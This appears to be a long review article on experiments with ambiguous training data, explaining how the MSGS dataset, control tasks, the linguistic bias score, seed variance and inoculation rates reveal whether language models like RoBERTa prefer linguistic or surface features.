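# Ambiguous training data and inoculation rates in experiments on which features language models prefer

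## Why ambiguous training data reveal a model's preferences

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers often train it further on a narrower task, such as sorting sentences into two classes, and the examples for that task nearly always fit more than one rule. In experiments with ambiguous training data, the experimenter picks two rules in advance, builds a training set that fits both equally well, and then tests the model on sentences where the rules give different answers. The model's answers show which rule it learned, and so which kind of rule it tends to learn when the data fit both.

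Every learner faces ambiguous data, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner who hears that a blue triangle is a "blick", which could mean either "triangle" or "blue object". If the learner settles on one meaning, it does so because of its inductive bias, the tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. A bias can exclude a rule altogether or just make one rule more likely than another. Learners need some bias to generalise beyond the examples they have seen.

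For language, a pair of sentences adapted from Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, shows the choice. Suppose the training set gives "The cats who eat mice are purring" the label 1 and "Cats who are eating mice purr" the label 0. A model could learn that label 1 goes with sentences containing "the". That is a surface feature, a property readable from the string itself, like length or capitalisation. Or the model could learn that label 1 goes with sentences whose main verb is in the "-ing" form. That is a linguistic feature, because finding the main verb takes grammatical analysis: both sentences contain a word in "-ing", and only in the first is it the main verb. Training examples like these, whose labels fit both features, are ambiguous data. Now delete "the" from the first sentence. "Cats who eat mice are purring" gets label 1 under the main-verb rule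 and label 0 under the "the" rule, which makes it a disambiguating example. (A real experiment has to vary its sentences a good deal more than this, or a cruder rule such as "the last word ends in -ing" would work too.)

A standard test would not separate the two rules. Benchmark builders normally split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so an accidental pattern in the training part also holds in the test part. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers who had to write contradictions often just inserted the word "not". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will therefore do well on the test part, but it will wrongly judge that "the man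 is not sleeping" contradicts "the man is awake".

In current language models, the bias comes from pretraining as well as from the design of the network. Developers first pretrain the network on a large amount of raw text, typically by having it fill in blanks in sentences. BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, according to Linzen. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained network, two networks with the same design but different pretraining can learn different rules from the same labelled examples. Warstadt and colleagues distinguish two things a model might gain from pretraining, the ability to represent a linguistic feature and a tendency to use it. A model may represent a feature, in the sense that the information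 is present inside the network, and still not use it when a surface feature would suffice. Ambiguous data provide evidence about which features a model uses. In this literature, a model's "preference" is only the feature its answers follow when the linguistic and surface features conflict.

### A design from the study of language learning

The design comes from an old argument about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?", and either of two rules would produce this question. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front, while a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main verb. The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle". The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?", which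 no learner of English ends up saying. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely if ever hear sentences that would show which rule is correct, yet they all learn the hierarchical one, so the preference for hierarchy must be innate. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

Most critics have attacked the claim about what children hear. Warstadt and Bowman (2020) trace the exchange in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* Pullum and Scholz searched corpora and found sentences in natural speech that separate the two rules. Legate and Yang replied that there were too few to matter, and Reali and Christiansen objected that a child could also learn from other sentences. This last objection relies on the distinction between direct evidence, a sentence that separates the two rules, and indirect evidence, other data from which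 a learner could infer the right rule. The dispute continues. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained networks on amounts of text comparable to what a child hears. The networks did better than chance on the classic constructions from as little as 10 million words, but they benefited less from additional text than children do.

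In *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, Wilson (2006) used a laboratory experiment to control what learners heard, which nobody can do with a child. Twenty-two American students learned a spoken "language game" in which "k" and hard "g" at the start of made-up words turned into "ch" and "j". One group heard the change only before the vowel of "keep" and the other only before the vowel of "cape". The training included no "k" or "g" words with the other vowel. Wilson then tested both groups on both vowels. The "cape" group made the change about 34% of the time before either vowel, while the "keep" group made it 48% of the time before its trained vowel and only about 14% of the time before the new one. The groups had mirror-image training, so the asymmetry must have come from the learners. It also matches a pattern in the world's languages, where languages that make the change before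 the "cape" vowel generally also make it before the "keep" vowel. Wilson called this the poverty of the stimulus method. He pointed out that the input in such an experiment is indisputably poor, whereas people argue about whether a child's is. He added that adult participants bring other knowledge with them, a caveat that also applies to pretrained models.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, applied the same logic to neural networks and the walrus questions. They trained 1,200 small networks from scratch on an artificial fragment of English, with 120,000 sentences in each training set. The networks learned to repeat some sentences and turn others into questions, but never saw a question made from a sentence with a relative clause on its subject, the only type that separates the linear rule from the hierarchical one. They did see such sentences in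 the repetition task, so the sentence type would not be new to them. At test, even the best design produced the whole question correctly only about 13% of the time, so the team scored just the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart. Of six network designs, one strongly preferred the main auxiliary. Results also varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In one design, most networks scored low but one scored almost perfectly, so a single training run is weak evidence about a model's bias.

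A preference on one task may also reflect some quirk of that task, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task in their 2020 study. A network had to put past-tense sentences into the present and make each verb agree either with its subject (the hierarchical rule) or with the nearest noun (the linear rule). Two of the sequential designs had tended to use the hierarchical rule when forming questions, but both used only the linear rule here. Only a network whose structure followed the correct parse of each sentence chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks. When the team instead used training sets that clearly supported one rule, both sequential and tree-structured networks learned that rule. The networks that preferred the linear rule could therefore learn the hierarchical one from the right examples. Later work on inoculation measures how many such examples are needed.

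Those networks had no pretraining on natural text. Warstadt and Bowman applied the design to BERT, fine-tuning it on four ambiguous classification tasks with 20 runs each. In the most informative task, the label depended on an arbitrary rule, whether the verb inside a relative clause was in the past tense. That verb always came first in the training sentences, as in "The critic who sang arias praised a lady", so "the first verb is past" worked equally well, but it came second in the test sentences. BERT is unlikely to have learned this classification in pretraining, whereas it might already have known which questions are grammatical. Yet the median run classified over 99% of the test pairs correctly by the structural rule, against 25% for random guessing. BERT also favored the structural rule on question formation and, less consistently, on reflexive pronouns. It failed on the task with words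 like "any", which need a negation in the right place, with a median of about 0%.

However careful the test, it shows only that a model's answers agree with one of the two chosen rules, and they may also agree with a third rule that nobody thought of. Warstadt and Bowman ruled out one such rule (looking for "who" directly before an auxiliary) and conceded that others surely remain. They estimated a chance of about 5% that accidental surface rules would mimic structural ones in at least three of four tasks. That estimate assumes, for convenience rather than from evidence, that a stray rule is equally likely to produce any of the four possible patterns of answers on a test pair. Agreement across many unrelated tasks is better protection against stray rules than any such calculation.

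*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies this design to pretraining, using ambiguous and disambiguating versions of Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese.

### Where "inoculation" comes from

An experiment with fully ambiguous training data shows which feature a model prefers, but less about how strongly it prefers it. Two models that follow the surface feature on every test sentence look identical, even though a few contrary training examples might change one and not the other. The method for measuring this difference came from a neighbouring field, where it was developed for a different problem.

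By 2019 researchers had built many challenge datasets, which are collections of altered test items that people handle well but models do very poorly on. One of them added the phrase "and false is not true" to sentences in an inference task, which doesn't change the logic but confuses a model that has learned to associate negation with contradiction. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) asked what such a failure means. They trained a model normally, continued its training on a small number of challenge examples, and then tested it again on both the original and challenge test sets. In their metaphor, the model is the patient and the challenge data are the pathogen. They distinguished three outcomes.

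If the model now does well on both test sets, its earlier failure was due to a lack of variety in the original training data. This happened with the negation set, where one model closed over 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set.

If performance stays the same on both test sets, the challenge has exposed a weakness in the model itself, which cannot adapt even after some exposure to the challenge examples. This happened with misspelled words, even for a version of the model that read individual characters.

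If performance on the original test set drops, the two datasets conflict in some way. This case is the hardest to interpret. One model closed the whole gap on a numerical reasoning set with 100 examples but got worse at the original task. It almost certainly had not learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score above 80% on that set, partly because nearly all hypotheses containing "more than" or "less than" had the same label.

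The numerical case hints at a problem with the favourable outcome as well. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argued that a model can recover on a challenge set by fitting the peculiarities of that set, without learning the phenomenon it targets. A BERT-based model they trained on one range of numbers failed to generalise to another, a failure that a test within a single range might well have missed. The same objection applies to any experiment that counts how many examples a model needs before its score improves, so the score has to be measured on sentences unlike those used for inoculation.

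Warstadt and colleagues (2020) use the word "inoculation" differently from Liu and colleagues, who added the extra examples after normal training to determine whether the data or the model was at fault. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, which use a purpose-built dataset called MSGS, the training set is deliberately ambiguous except for a small share of disambiguating examples, labelled according to the linguistic feature, so the model sees both kinds together. The amount of inoculation serves as a measure of bias. If two models both follow the surface feature on fully ambiguous data, the one that needs fewer disambiguating examples to switch to the linguistic feature has the stronger linguistic bias. Inoculation prompting is a different technique, introduced by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in *Inoculation Prompting* and by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) in a paper with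 the same main title. It changes the training prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour and drops that request at test time, without adding any disambiguating examples.

Three quantities matter when interpreting the results of such experiments. The first is the inoculation rate, the share of the training set made up of disambiguating examples that the experimenter added on purpose. Warstadt and colleagues used rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. The second is the amount of pretraining, which affects how much inoculation a model needs and ranged from 1 million to about 30 billion words in their models. The third is leakage, meaning disambiguating examples left by accident in data that should be ambiguous. Sentences written from templates can in principle be free of them, but natural text has to be filtered, and filters miss some. Yang and colleagues put the direct evidence in their child-scale corpus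 at 0.22% for question formation, which is above the lowest inoculation rate Warstadt and colleagues used, and at 0.067% for reflexive pronouns, which is below it.

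## Building the ambiguous data and scoring the preference

The inoculation experiments use the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), whose data and code were archived by Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020). How the team built the sentences and turned the model's answers into a score affects what an experiment on MSGS can show about the model's preference.

### Nine features and twenty tasks

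Warstadt and colleagues chose four linguistic features and five surface features, each a narrow example of a broad category. The morphology feature, for instance, is just whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb.

| Kind | Feature | Question about the sentence | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb? | The cats slept | The cats meow |
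| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Does it have an adjective? | Lincoln was tall | Lincoln was president |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it a control construction? | Sue is eager to sleep | Sue is likely to sleep |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? | Cats who eat mice are purring | Cats who are eating mice purr |
| Surface | Absolute position | Is "the" the first word? | The cat chased a mouse | A cat chased a mouse |
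| Surface | Length | Is it longer than a set number of words? | The cat chased a mouse | The cat meowed |
| Surface | Lexical content | Does "the" occur anywhere? | That cat chased the mouse | That cat chased a mouse |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? | The cat chased a mouse | A cat chased the mouse |
| Surface | Orthography | Is it in title case? | The Cat Chased a Mouse | The cat chased a mouse |

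In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. Linguists call this pattern control. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the whole event of her sleeping, and the pattern is called raising. The two sentences differ in a single word, so a model can distinguish the constructions only if it has learned how the two adjectives behave.

The surface features are simpler, but not all of them are trivial for the model. The experiments use RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pretraining. Its input is split into pieces that can be smaller than a word, so the model has to infer even a sentence's length in words from those pieces.

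Pairing every linguistic feature with every surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks of 50,000 sentences each. In every task, the model sorts sentences into class 1 and class 0. A program generates the sentences by filling templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 grammatically labeled entries. Many of the sentences are odd, like "The lawyer was sinking all canoes", but none of the nine features depends on plausibility, so the oddness should not affect a model that uses one of them.

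### One group of eight sentences

The program writes sentences in groups of eight, which Warstadt and colleagues call paradigms. Each group has one sentence for each combination of three choices: whether the sentence has the linguistic feature, whether it has the surface feature, and whether it comes from the training templates or a separate set of test templates. The group below is from the task that sets "the main verb is in the '-ing' form" against "the sentence contains 'the'".

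| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | 1 | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | 0 | 0 |
| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | 1 | 0 |
| Inoculation | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | 0 | 1 |
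| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | 1 | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | 1 | 1 |
| Auxiliary | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | 0 | 0 |

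Both training sentences contain a verb in "-ing", so a model cannot distinguish them by looking for the suffix. In the sentence with label 1, the "-ing" verb is the main verb, "hating", while in the other it is "destroying", which is in a subordinate clause. "The" occurs only in the sentence with label 1, so a rule based on the form of the main verb and a rule based on the presence of "the" both fit the pair.

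The inoculation sentences are the same two with "the" and "some" swapped. The features then disagree, and training uses only the linguistic label, so the sentence with "hating" is still labeled 1 even though it no longer contains "the". In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 10 such sentences replace ambiguous ones at an inoculation rate of 0.1%, and 100 do at a rate of 1%.

The test sentences also separate the two features, but in a new pattern. The subject, "these reports", is now followed by a clause, and the main verb comes after it. The auxiliary sentences share this pattern, but the two features agree again. A model that has learned either rule should classify them correctly, so Warstadt and colleagues use them to check how well a model handles the unfamiliar templates.

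The auxiliary sentences can also reveal that a model has learned an unintended rule. In the training pair above, label 1 also goes with the sentence whose first verb is in "-ing". On the test pair, this rule gives 0 for the sentence whose first verb is "built" and 1 for the sentence whose first verb is "were building", the same answers as a model that looks for "the". From the test pair alone, an experimenter would mistake a "first verb" model for a "the" model, but the "first verb" model gets both auxiliary sentences wrong. The full task uses six sentence types and varies the position of the clauses, so this rule should fail on some of the training data. Other unintended rules may still fit all of it, and a poor result on the auxiliary sentences is a sign of one.

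### Why the test sentences use other templates and other words

The experiment makes sense only if a model needs the linguistic rule to do well at test. This is hard to guarantee because sentences from templates are so alike. Warstadt and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's finding that classifiers can score perfectly on arbitrary tasks with random labels, provided the training and test data are of the same kind. In MSGS, the inoculating sentences come from the training templates and the test sentences come from new ones, so a model cannot pass by recognising a template or a key part of one. This separation also helps with Rozen and colleagues' objection to challenge sets, that a model may recover by fitting the peculiarities of the added examples.

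Features that depend on particular words need new words in the test as well as new templates. Otherwise, a model could pass the irregular-verb test by memorising "slept" and a few dozen other verbs during training. The team split the irregular verbs into separate lists for training and testing, and did the same with the adjectives and with words like "eager" and "likely". They did not split the verbs in "-ing", presumably because the suffix marks the form whatever the verb is. For the order of "the" and "a", they split the arrangements instead. A sentence with four determiners has six ways of placing "the" somewhere before "a", and the training and test templates use different arrangements.

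Some linguistic features needed extra controls so that a model couldn't detect them from surface cues. The sentences without an irregular past-tense verb contain only plural present-tense verbs such as "meow", because a model could have used the "-s" in "meows" or the "have" in "have meowed" to identify these sentences. The adjective in a sentence like "Lincoln was tall" is always a single lowercase word after the verb, so the test sentences include nouns such as "president" that fit the same slot.

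### Control tasks

A model that follows "the" on the test sentences may prefer "the", or it may be unable to find the main verb. To separate these explanations, MSGS includes nine control tasks, one for each feature, with 30,000 sentences each. Only one feature varies in a control task, so the labels are unambiguous and the sentences come in groups of four, with and without the feature from both the training and the test templates.

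Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned every model on every control task and scored the results from -1 to 1. If a model scored below 0.7 on a feature's control at a given learning rate (the setting for how strongly each example changes the network), they discarded the model's results at that rate on all tasks involving the feature. Most models passed most controls. The team also tried a feature for whether a sentence contains two antonyms, as in "The little girl likes the big dog", but left it out of the dataset because only the most heavily pretrained model could learn it even from unambiguous labels.

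Passing a control shows that a model can learn the feature when nothing competes with it, but not that it learns both features equally easily. The cutoff score of 0.7 corresponds to only about 85% correct answers. A model that just passes the control for a linguistic feature would probably score no more than about 0.7 on the ambiguous task even if it ignored the surface feature completely. Part of a low score can therefore reflect limited ability.

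### The linguistic bias score

To score a model, Warstadt and colleagues treat the linguistic labels of the disambiguating test sentences as the correct answers and count four outcomes. True positives (TP) are sentences with label 1 that the model puts in class 1, and true negatives (TN) are sentences with label 0 that it puts in class 0. False positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) are the sentences it wrongly puts in class 1 and class 0. The linguistic bias score (LBS) is the Matthews correlation between answers and labels:

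$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A score of 1 means the model follows the linguistic feature on every sentence. A score of -1 means it gets every linguistic label wrong, which shows a systematic preference for the surface feature because the surface label is always the opposite of the linguistic one on these sentences.

The formula becomes much simpler in the usual case. Suppose the test set has N sentences with label 1 and N with label 0, and the model gets the same share, a, of each group right. Then TP and TN both equal aN, while FP and FN both equal (1 - a)N. The numerator is a²N² - (1 - a)²N², which simplifies to (2a - 1)N². Each bracket under the root equals N, so the denominator is N², and

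$$\text{LBS} = 2a - 1$$

A model that follows the linguistic feature on 90% of the sentences scores 0.8, and one that follows it on 10% scores -0.8. At the same overall accuracy, the score is a little further from zero if the model is better on one class than on the other. The score is (p + q - 1) divided by the square root of 1 - (p - q)², where p is the share of 1s the model gets right and q is the share of 0s it gets right. A model that gets all of the 1s and 80% of the 0s right is also 90% accurate, but it scores 0.82.

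*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of result on a different scale. Si, Friedman and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-3 with 16 ambiguous labelled examples and did no fine-tuning. Their measure, h-accuracy, is the share of disambiguating test items on which the model's answer matches feature h. The h-accuracies of two competing features add up to 1, and on a balanced test set 0.5 means no preference. They read the difference between the two as the model's bias. If the h-accuracy of one feature is a, that difference is a - (1 - a), or 2a - 1, which equals the LBS under the same assumptions. On tasks other than sentiment analysis, the original GPT-3 averaged 39.5% on the feature that the dataset's own labels track, and a version with extra training on instructions averaged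 59.1%. On the LBS scale these would be about -0.21 and 0.18.

*Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (Kuribayashi and Baldwin, 2023) tested whether seeing pictures helps a model choose the hierarchical rule for subject-verb agreement. It scored the model's answers with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of the classes. A class's F1 score combines the share of the model's answers for that class that are right with the share of the class's members that the model finds. Macro-F1 equals accuracy when the classes are balanced and have equal error rates, so 50 is chance and lower values point to the linear rule. The two measures differ for a model that gives the same answer every time.

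| Behaviour on a balanced disambiguating test set | LBS | Accuracy on linguistic labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the linguistic feature | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| Follows it on 90% of each class | 0.8 | 90% | 90 |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| Gives the same answer to every sentence | 0 (by convention) | 50% | 33 |
| Always follows the surface feature | -1 | 0% | 0 |

A macro-F1 of 33 looks like a preference for the surface rule, but a model that has learned neither rule can produce it.

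When the model has to produce a sentence, random guessing can score below 50%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scores question formation by accuracy on disambiguating sentences, where the hierarchical rule gives about 100% and the linear rule about 0%. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, put random guessing on this task at about 25%. Converting that accuracy to a preference score with 2a - 1 would give -0.5, wrongly suggesting a surface preference in a model that has learned neither rule.

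### What a score near zero can mean

By definition, an LBS of 0 means that the model shows neither bias. Several quite different kinds of behaviour produce it.

The model may combine the two features. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, explains MSGS with a task in which sentences labeled 1 have both an adjective and "the", and sentences labeled 0 have neither. "The big dog barked" is a 1 and "A dog barked" is a 0. A model could learn to answer 1 only if a sentence has both features. At test it would answer 0 to both "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked". One answer agrees with the linguistic labels and the other does not, so the model scores 0, although it always uses both features. A model that answers 1 if either feature is present would answer 1 to both sentences and also score 0.

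Reporting errors separately for each kind of sentence reveals such rules. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, did this in experiments with sequences of numbers. They split the test items into those with both features, those with neither, those with only the target feature (the one that determines the label) and those with only the competing, "spurious" feature. All their models eventually did well on items with both features, but not on items with only the target feature. A rule that requires both features would produce this pattern, as would a rule that uses only the spurious feature. Items with only the spurious feature distinguish the two rules, because only the second gets them wrong.

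In their experiments with English sentences, Lovering and colleagues counted a model as having adopted the target feature once its F-score exceeded 0.99. They often could not generate sentences with only the target feature, so the test sets contained none, and a model that answers 1 only when both features are present would pass. MSGS tests sentences with only the target feature as well as sentences with only the other feature, so the same model would score 0 there.

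A near-zero score can also come from a rule based on some third property. If a property fits the training labels but is unrelated to both features in the test sentences, a model that relies on it will agree with the linguistic labels about half the time. The auxiliary sentences help distinguish this model from one that combines the two intended features, because the combining model still labels those sentences correctly, while the model with the unrelated rule gets only about half of them right.

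A model can also get an extreme score by following a third rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) gives an example from the task of changing past-tense sentences to the present tense. A model could get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun in the sentence, which in this dataset is always the main verb's subject. The paper therefore also uses a stricter measure that requires every verb to be right. In "The zebras that the peacock amuses smile", the first-noun rule gets "smile" right but gives "amuse" instead of "amuses".

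### Averages over tasks

Averaging over tasks can change the sign of the result. The BabyLM competition used a reduced version of MSGS, and its leaderboard gave the winning model, ELC-BERT, a score of 0.47. The model's developers, Charpentier and Samuel (2023), report a score of -0.26 from their own evaluation in *Not all layers are equally as important*. The gap was larger for another entry, BootBERT, which scored 0.28 on the leaderboard but -0.68 in its developer's evaluation, reported in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (Samuel, 2023).

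Part of the explanation is probably that the leaderboard average included control tasks. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) describes the competition's version of MSGS as five unambiguous and six ambiguous tasks, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* takes the mean over all subtasks. Samuel averaged only the six ambiguous ones. A model that solves all five controls perfectly and has no preference on the other six tasks averages 5/11, or 0.45. Llama 2, a much larger model that the organisers ran for comparison, scored 0.26. If it solved the controls perfectly, its average on the ambiguous tasks must have been about -0.36, a clear surface preference.

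Pooling cannot fully explain BootBERT's 0.28, because perfect scores on five controls and an average of -0.68 on the rest would give only 0.08. Participants could also choose their own training settings, and Samuel points out that the competition used the same sentences for validation and the final test, which can inflate scores.

### Averages over runs

An average score over several training runs can hide differences between them. Researchers usually repeat a run with several seeds, numbers that fix its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose a share p of the runs always follow the linguistic feature and the rest always follow the surface feature. The average score is then p - (1 - p), or 2p - 1. A single model that follows the linguistic feature on a share p of the sentences gets the same score. An average of 0 might therefore mean that every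 run follows each feature on half the sentences, or that half the runs always follow the linguistic feature and the rest always follow the surface feature.

When the average is near 0, the standard deviation gives a first hint of whether each run commits to one rule or all runs are undecided. It is near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. Charpentier and Samuel report 0.5 for ELC-BERT and 0.2 for the model they started from, whose average was lower, at -0.42. The higher average and wider spread suggest that some runs moved far toward the linguistic feature while others stayed where they were, more than they suggest a small shift in every run. Both they and Samuel plotted the full distribution of scores as well as the averages, and Samuel gave the high variation as the reason.

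Qin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the question-formation task from McCoy and colleagues' experiments. They used the same 50 seeds for each of five data mixtures, which was enough to see the distribution of results clearly. Every mixture combined 50,000 ambiguous questions with 50,000 statements that the network only had to repeat. The mixtures differed in how many of these statements had a clause between subject and verb, which favours the hierarchical rule. On new ambiguous sentences, the runs were stable and agreed with each other.

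Qin and colleagues saved each network every 2,000 steps during 300,000 steps of training and computed the average change in its accuracy on disambiguating sentences from one saved version to the next. Every run with a stable accuracy ended at either 100% or 0%, whatever the mixture of training data. The mixture changed how many runs became stable and which rule they settled on. When 10% of the repeated statements favoured the linear rule, for example, some stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%. In the unstable runs, accuracy kept swinging, sometimes until the end of training. Their final scores could fall anywhere in between, so the two clusters are clear only when the unstable runs are excluded.

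An intermediate score from a single run may therefore only reflect where a fluctuating accuracy was when training stopped. However, when the repeated statements had fewer than five different sentence structures, runs became stable without settling on a general rule. Those networks applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen in training, or to similar ones, and guessed on the rest. To keep track of such cases, Qin and colleagues report the share of runs that end with accuracy above 95% or below 5%, which they count as committed to a rule. Reporting this share with the average is more informative than reporting the average alone.

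These were small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words and no pretraining, so the split into 100% and 0% may be less sharp for models like RoBERTa. Seeds matter less in some other tests. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on pairs of sentences in which the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seeds averaged 0.061, with a median of 0.020. But that scale compresses differences below chance, so a seed with 0% accuracy and a seed with 50% would be only 0.07 apart. Compressing them is reasonable if scores below chance are noise, but in an experiment with ambiguous data, 0% is a firm preference for the surface rule, and this scale would make it look like guessing.

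### How many runs an experiment needs

Most of these experiments used few runs. Lovering and colleagues used three seeds, Kuribayashi and Baldwin averaged two, and Si and colleagues averaged three samples of prompts. If the model in each run tends to follow one rule or the other, two or three runs are too few to establish what a model usually does.

Suppose half of all possible runs would adopt the linguistic rule and half the surface rule. The chance that three runs all adopt the linguistic rule is 1/8, and the chance that they all adopt the surface rule is the same. So three runs would agree a quarter of the time even though the model has no consistent preference.

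The calculation also works in the other direction. If three out of three runs adopt the linguistic rule, the true share of such runs could, by the usual 95% standard, be as low as the cube root of 0.025, or about 29%. For n runs that all agree, the lower limit is the nth root of 0.025.

| Number of runs, all with the same result | Chance of this if runs split evenly | Lowest true share compatible with it |
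|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 29% |
| 5 | 6% | 48% |
| 6 | 3% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 69% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 83% |
| 50 | practically zero | 93% |

Ruling out an even split takes at least six runs that all agree, and showing that more than 90% of runs would go the same way takes at least 36. The uncertainty is larger when runs disagree. If 25 of 50 runs adopt the linguistic rule, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

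Comparing two models takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose one model adopts the linguistic rule in all three of its runs and the other adopts the surface rule in all three. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the outcomes perfectly. If the models did not differ, three linguistic and three surface runs would therefore split this way 10% of the time. With four runs per model, and four outcomes of each kind, the chance is about 3%.

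In the MSGS experiments, the most heavily pretrained model has three runs for each combination of task and inoculation rate, each with a different learning rate. Each smaller amount of pretraining has nine runs per combination, with three pretrained models each run at three learning rates. These nine are not fully independent, because runs that start from the same pretrained model share any biases it has. At each inoculation rate, pooling all 20 tasks gives 60 scores for the most heavily pretrained model and 180 for each smaller amount of pretraining, before Warstadt and colleagues discard the runs that fail a control. Their conclusions about overall trends are therefore much better supported than any conclusion about a particular pair of features.

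## Pretraining quantity and inoculation rate in the RoBERTa experiments

Warstadt and colleagues used MSGS to test how much pretraining a model needs before it favours linguistic features over surface ones. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with RoBERTa-base, the public version of the model, whose training text they estimate at about 30 billion words. Most of these models could learn most of the linguistic features when there was no competing feature. But only RoBERTa-base regularly preferred linguistic features on fully ambiguous data, and models with less pretraining generally needed more inoculation to switch to them.

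### Thirteen models and 3,471 runs

The team recreated BERT's pretraining dataset, which consists of English Wikipedia and books from the self-publishing site Smashwords. They sampled whole articles and whole books to make pretraining sets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, each with about the same mix of the two sources. They also made sure that every word stem in the MSGS vocabulary occurs in the pretraining text, so that no model would fail a task because a word was missing from its pretraining text.

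A large network can overfit a small dataset, so the team tried networks of several sizes, from 15 million to 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also varied the number of training steps and the batch size, which is how many pieces of text the network processes in each step. They trained 25 models on each of the three smaller amounts of text and 10 on 1 billion words. For each amount, they kept three models of the same size, chosen for low perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that a model is as uncertain about a missing word, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

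The team then fine-tuned each of the 13 models on the 9 control tasks and on the 20 ambiguous tasks at inoculation rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1%, for a total of 9 + 20 × 4 = 89 training sets. They used three learning rates for each set, which gave 267 runs per model and 3,471 runs in all. Each run went through its training set five times in batches of 16 sentences. In pilot runs, larger batches and longer fine-tuning had worked no better.

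### Results with and without inoculation

Most models scored close to the maximum on most control tasks. The exceptions were the adjective feature and the control construction ("Sue is eager to sleep"), on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly.

On fully ambiguous data, the twelve smaller-scale models showed a clear surface bias overall. RoBERTa-base leaned towards the linguistic features but still followed the surface feature much of the time. Its results were most striking on the tasks in which label 1 always went with the word "the". A model can solve the training data in these tasks by looking for that word alone, but RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature without any inoculating examples, and no other model did.

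Inoculation moved the other models in the same direction. The table gives the interval in which the linguistic feature began to overtake the surface feature, with all 20 tasks pooled.

| Words of pretraining | Parameters | Perplexity of the three models | With no inoculation | Linguistic feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45 million | 134 to 153 | Surface bias | Not by 1% |
| 10 million | 125 million | 10.8 to 11.6 | Surface bias | Between 0.3% and 1% |
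| 100 million | 125 million | 4.6 to 5.0 | Surface bias | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | 125 million | 3.8 to 4.3 | Surface bias | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | 125 million | Not reported | Mixed, leaning linguistic | Already under way at 0% |

Warstadt and colleagues call this change a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. Four rates are too few to show whether the change is abrupt. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, they correspond to 0, 10, 30 and 100 inoculating sentences. A model that switches between 0.3% and 1% might do so all at once at the 50th sentence or gradually from the 31st to the 100th, and the measurements would look the same. Pooling the 20 tasks makes this even harder to judge, because tasks that each switch abruptly, but at different rates, would show a gradual change when combined.

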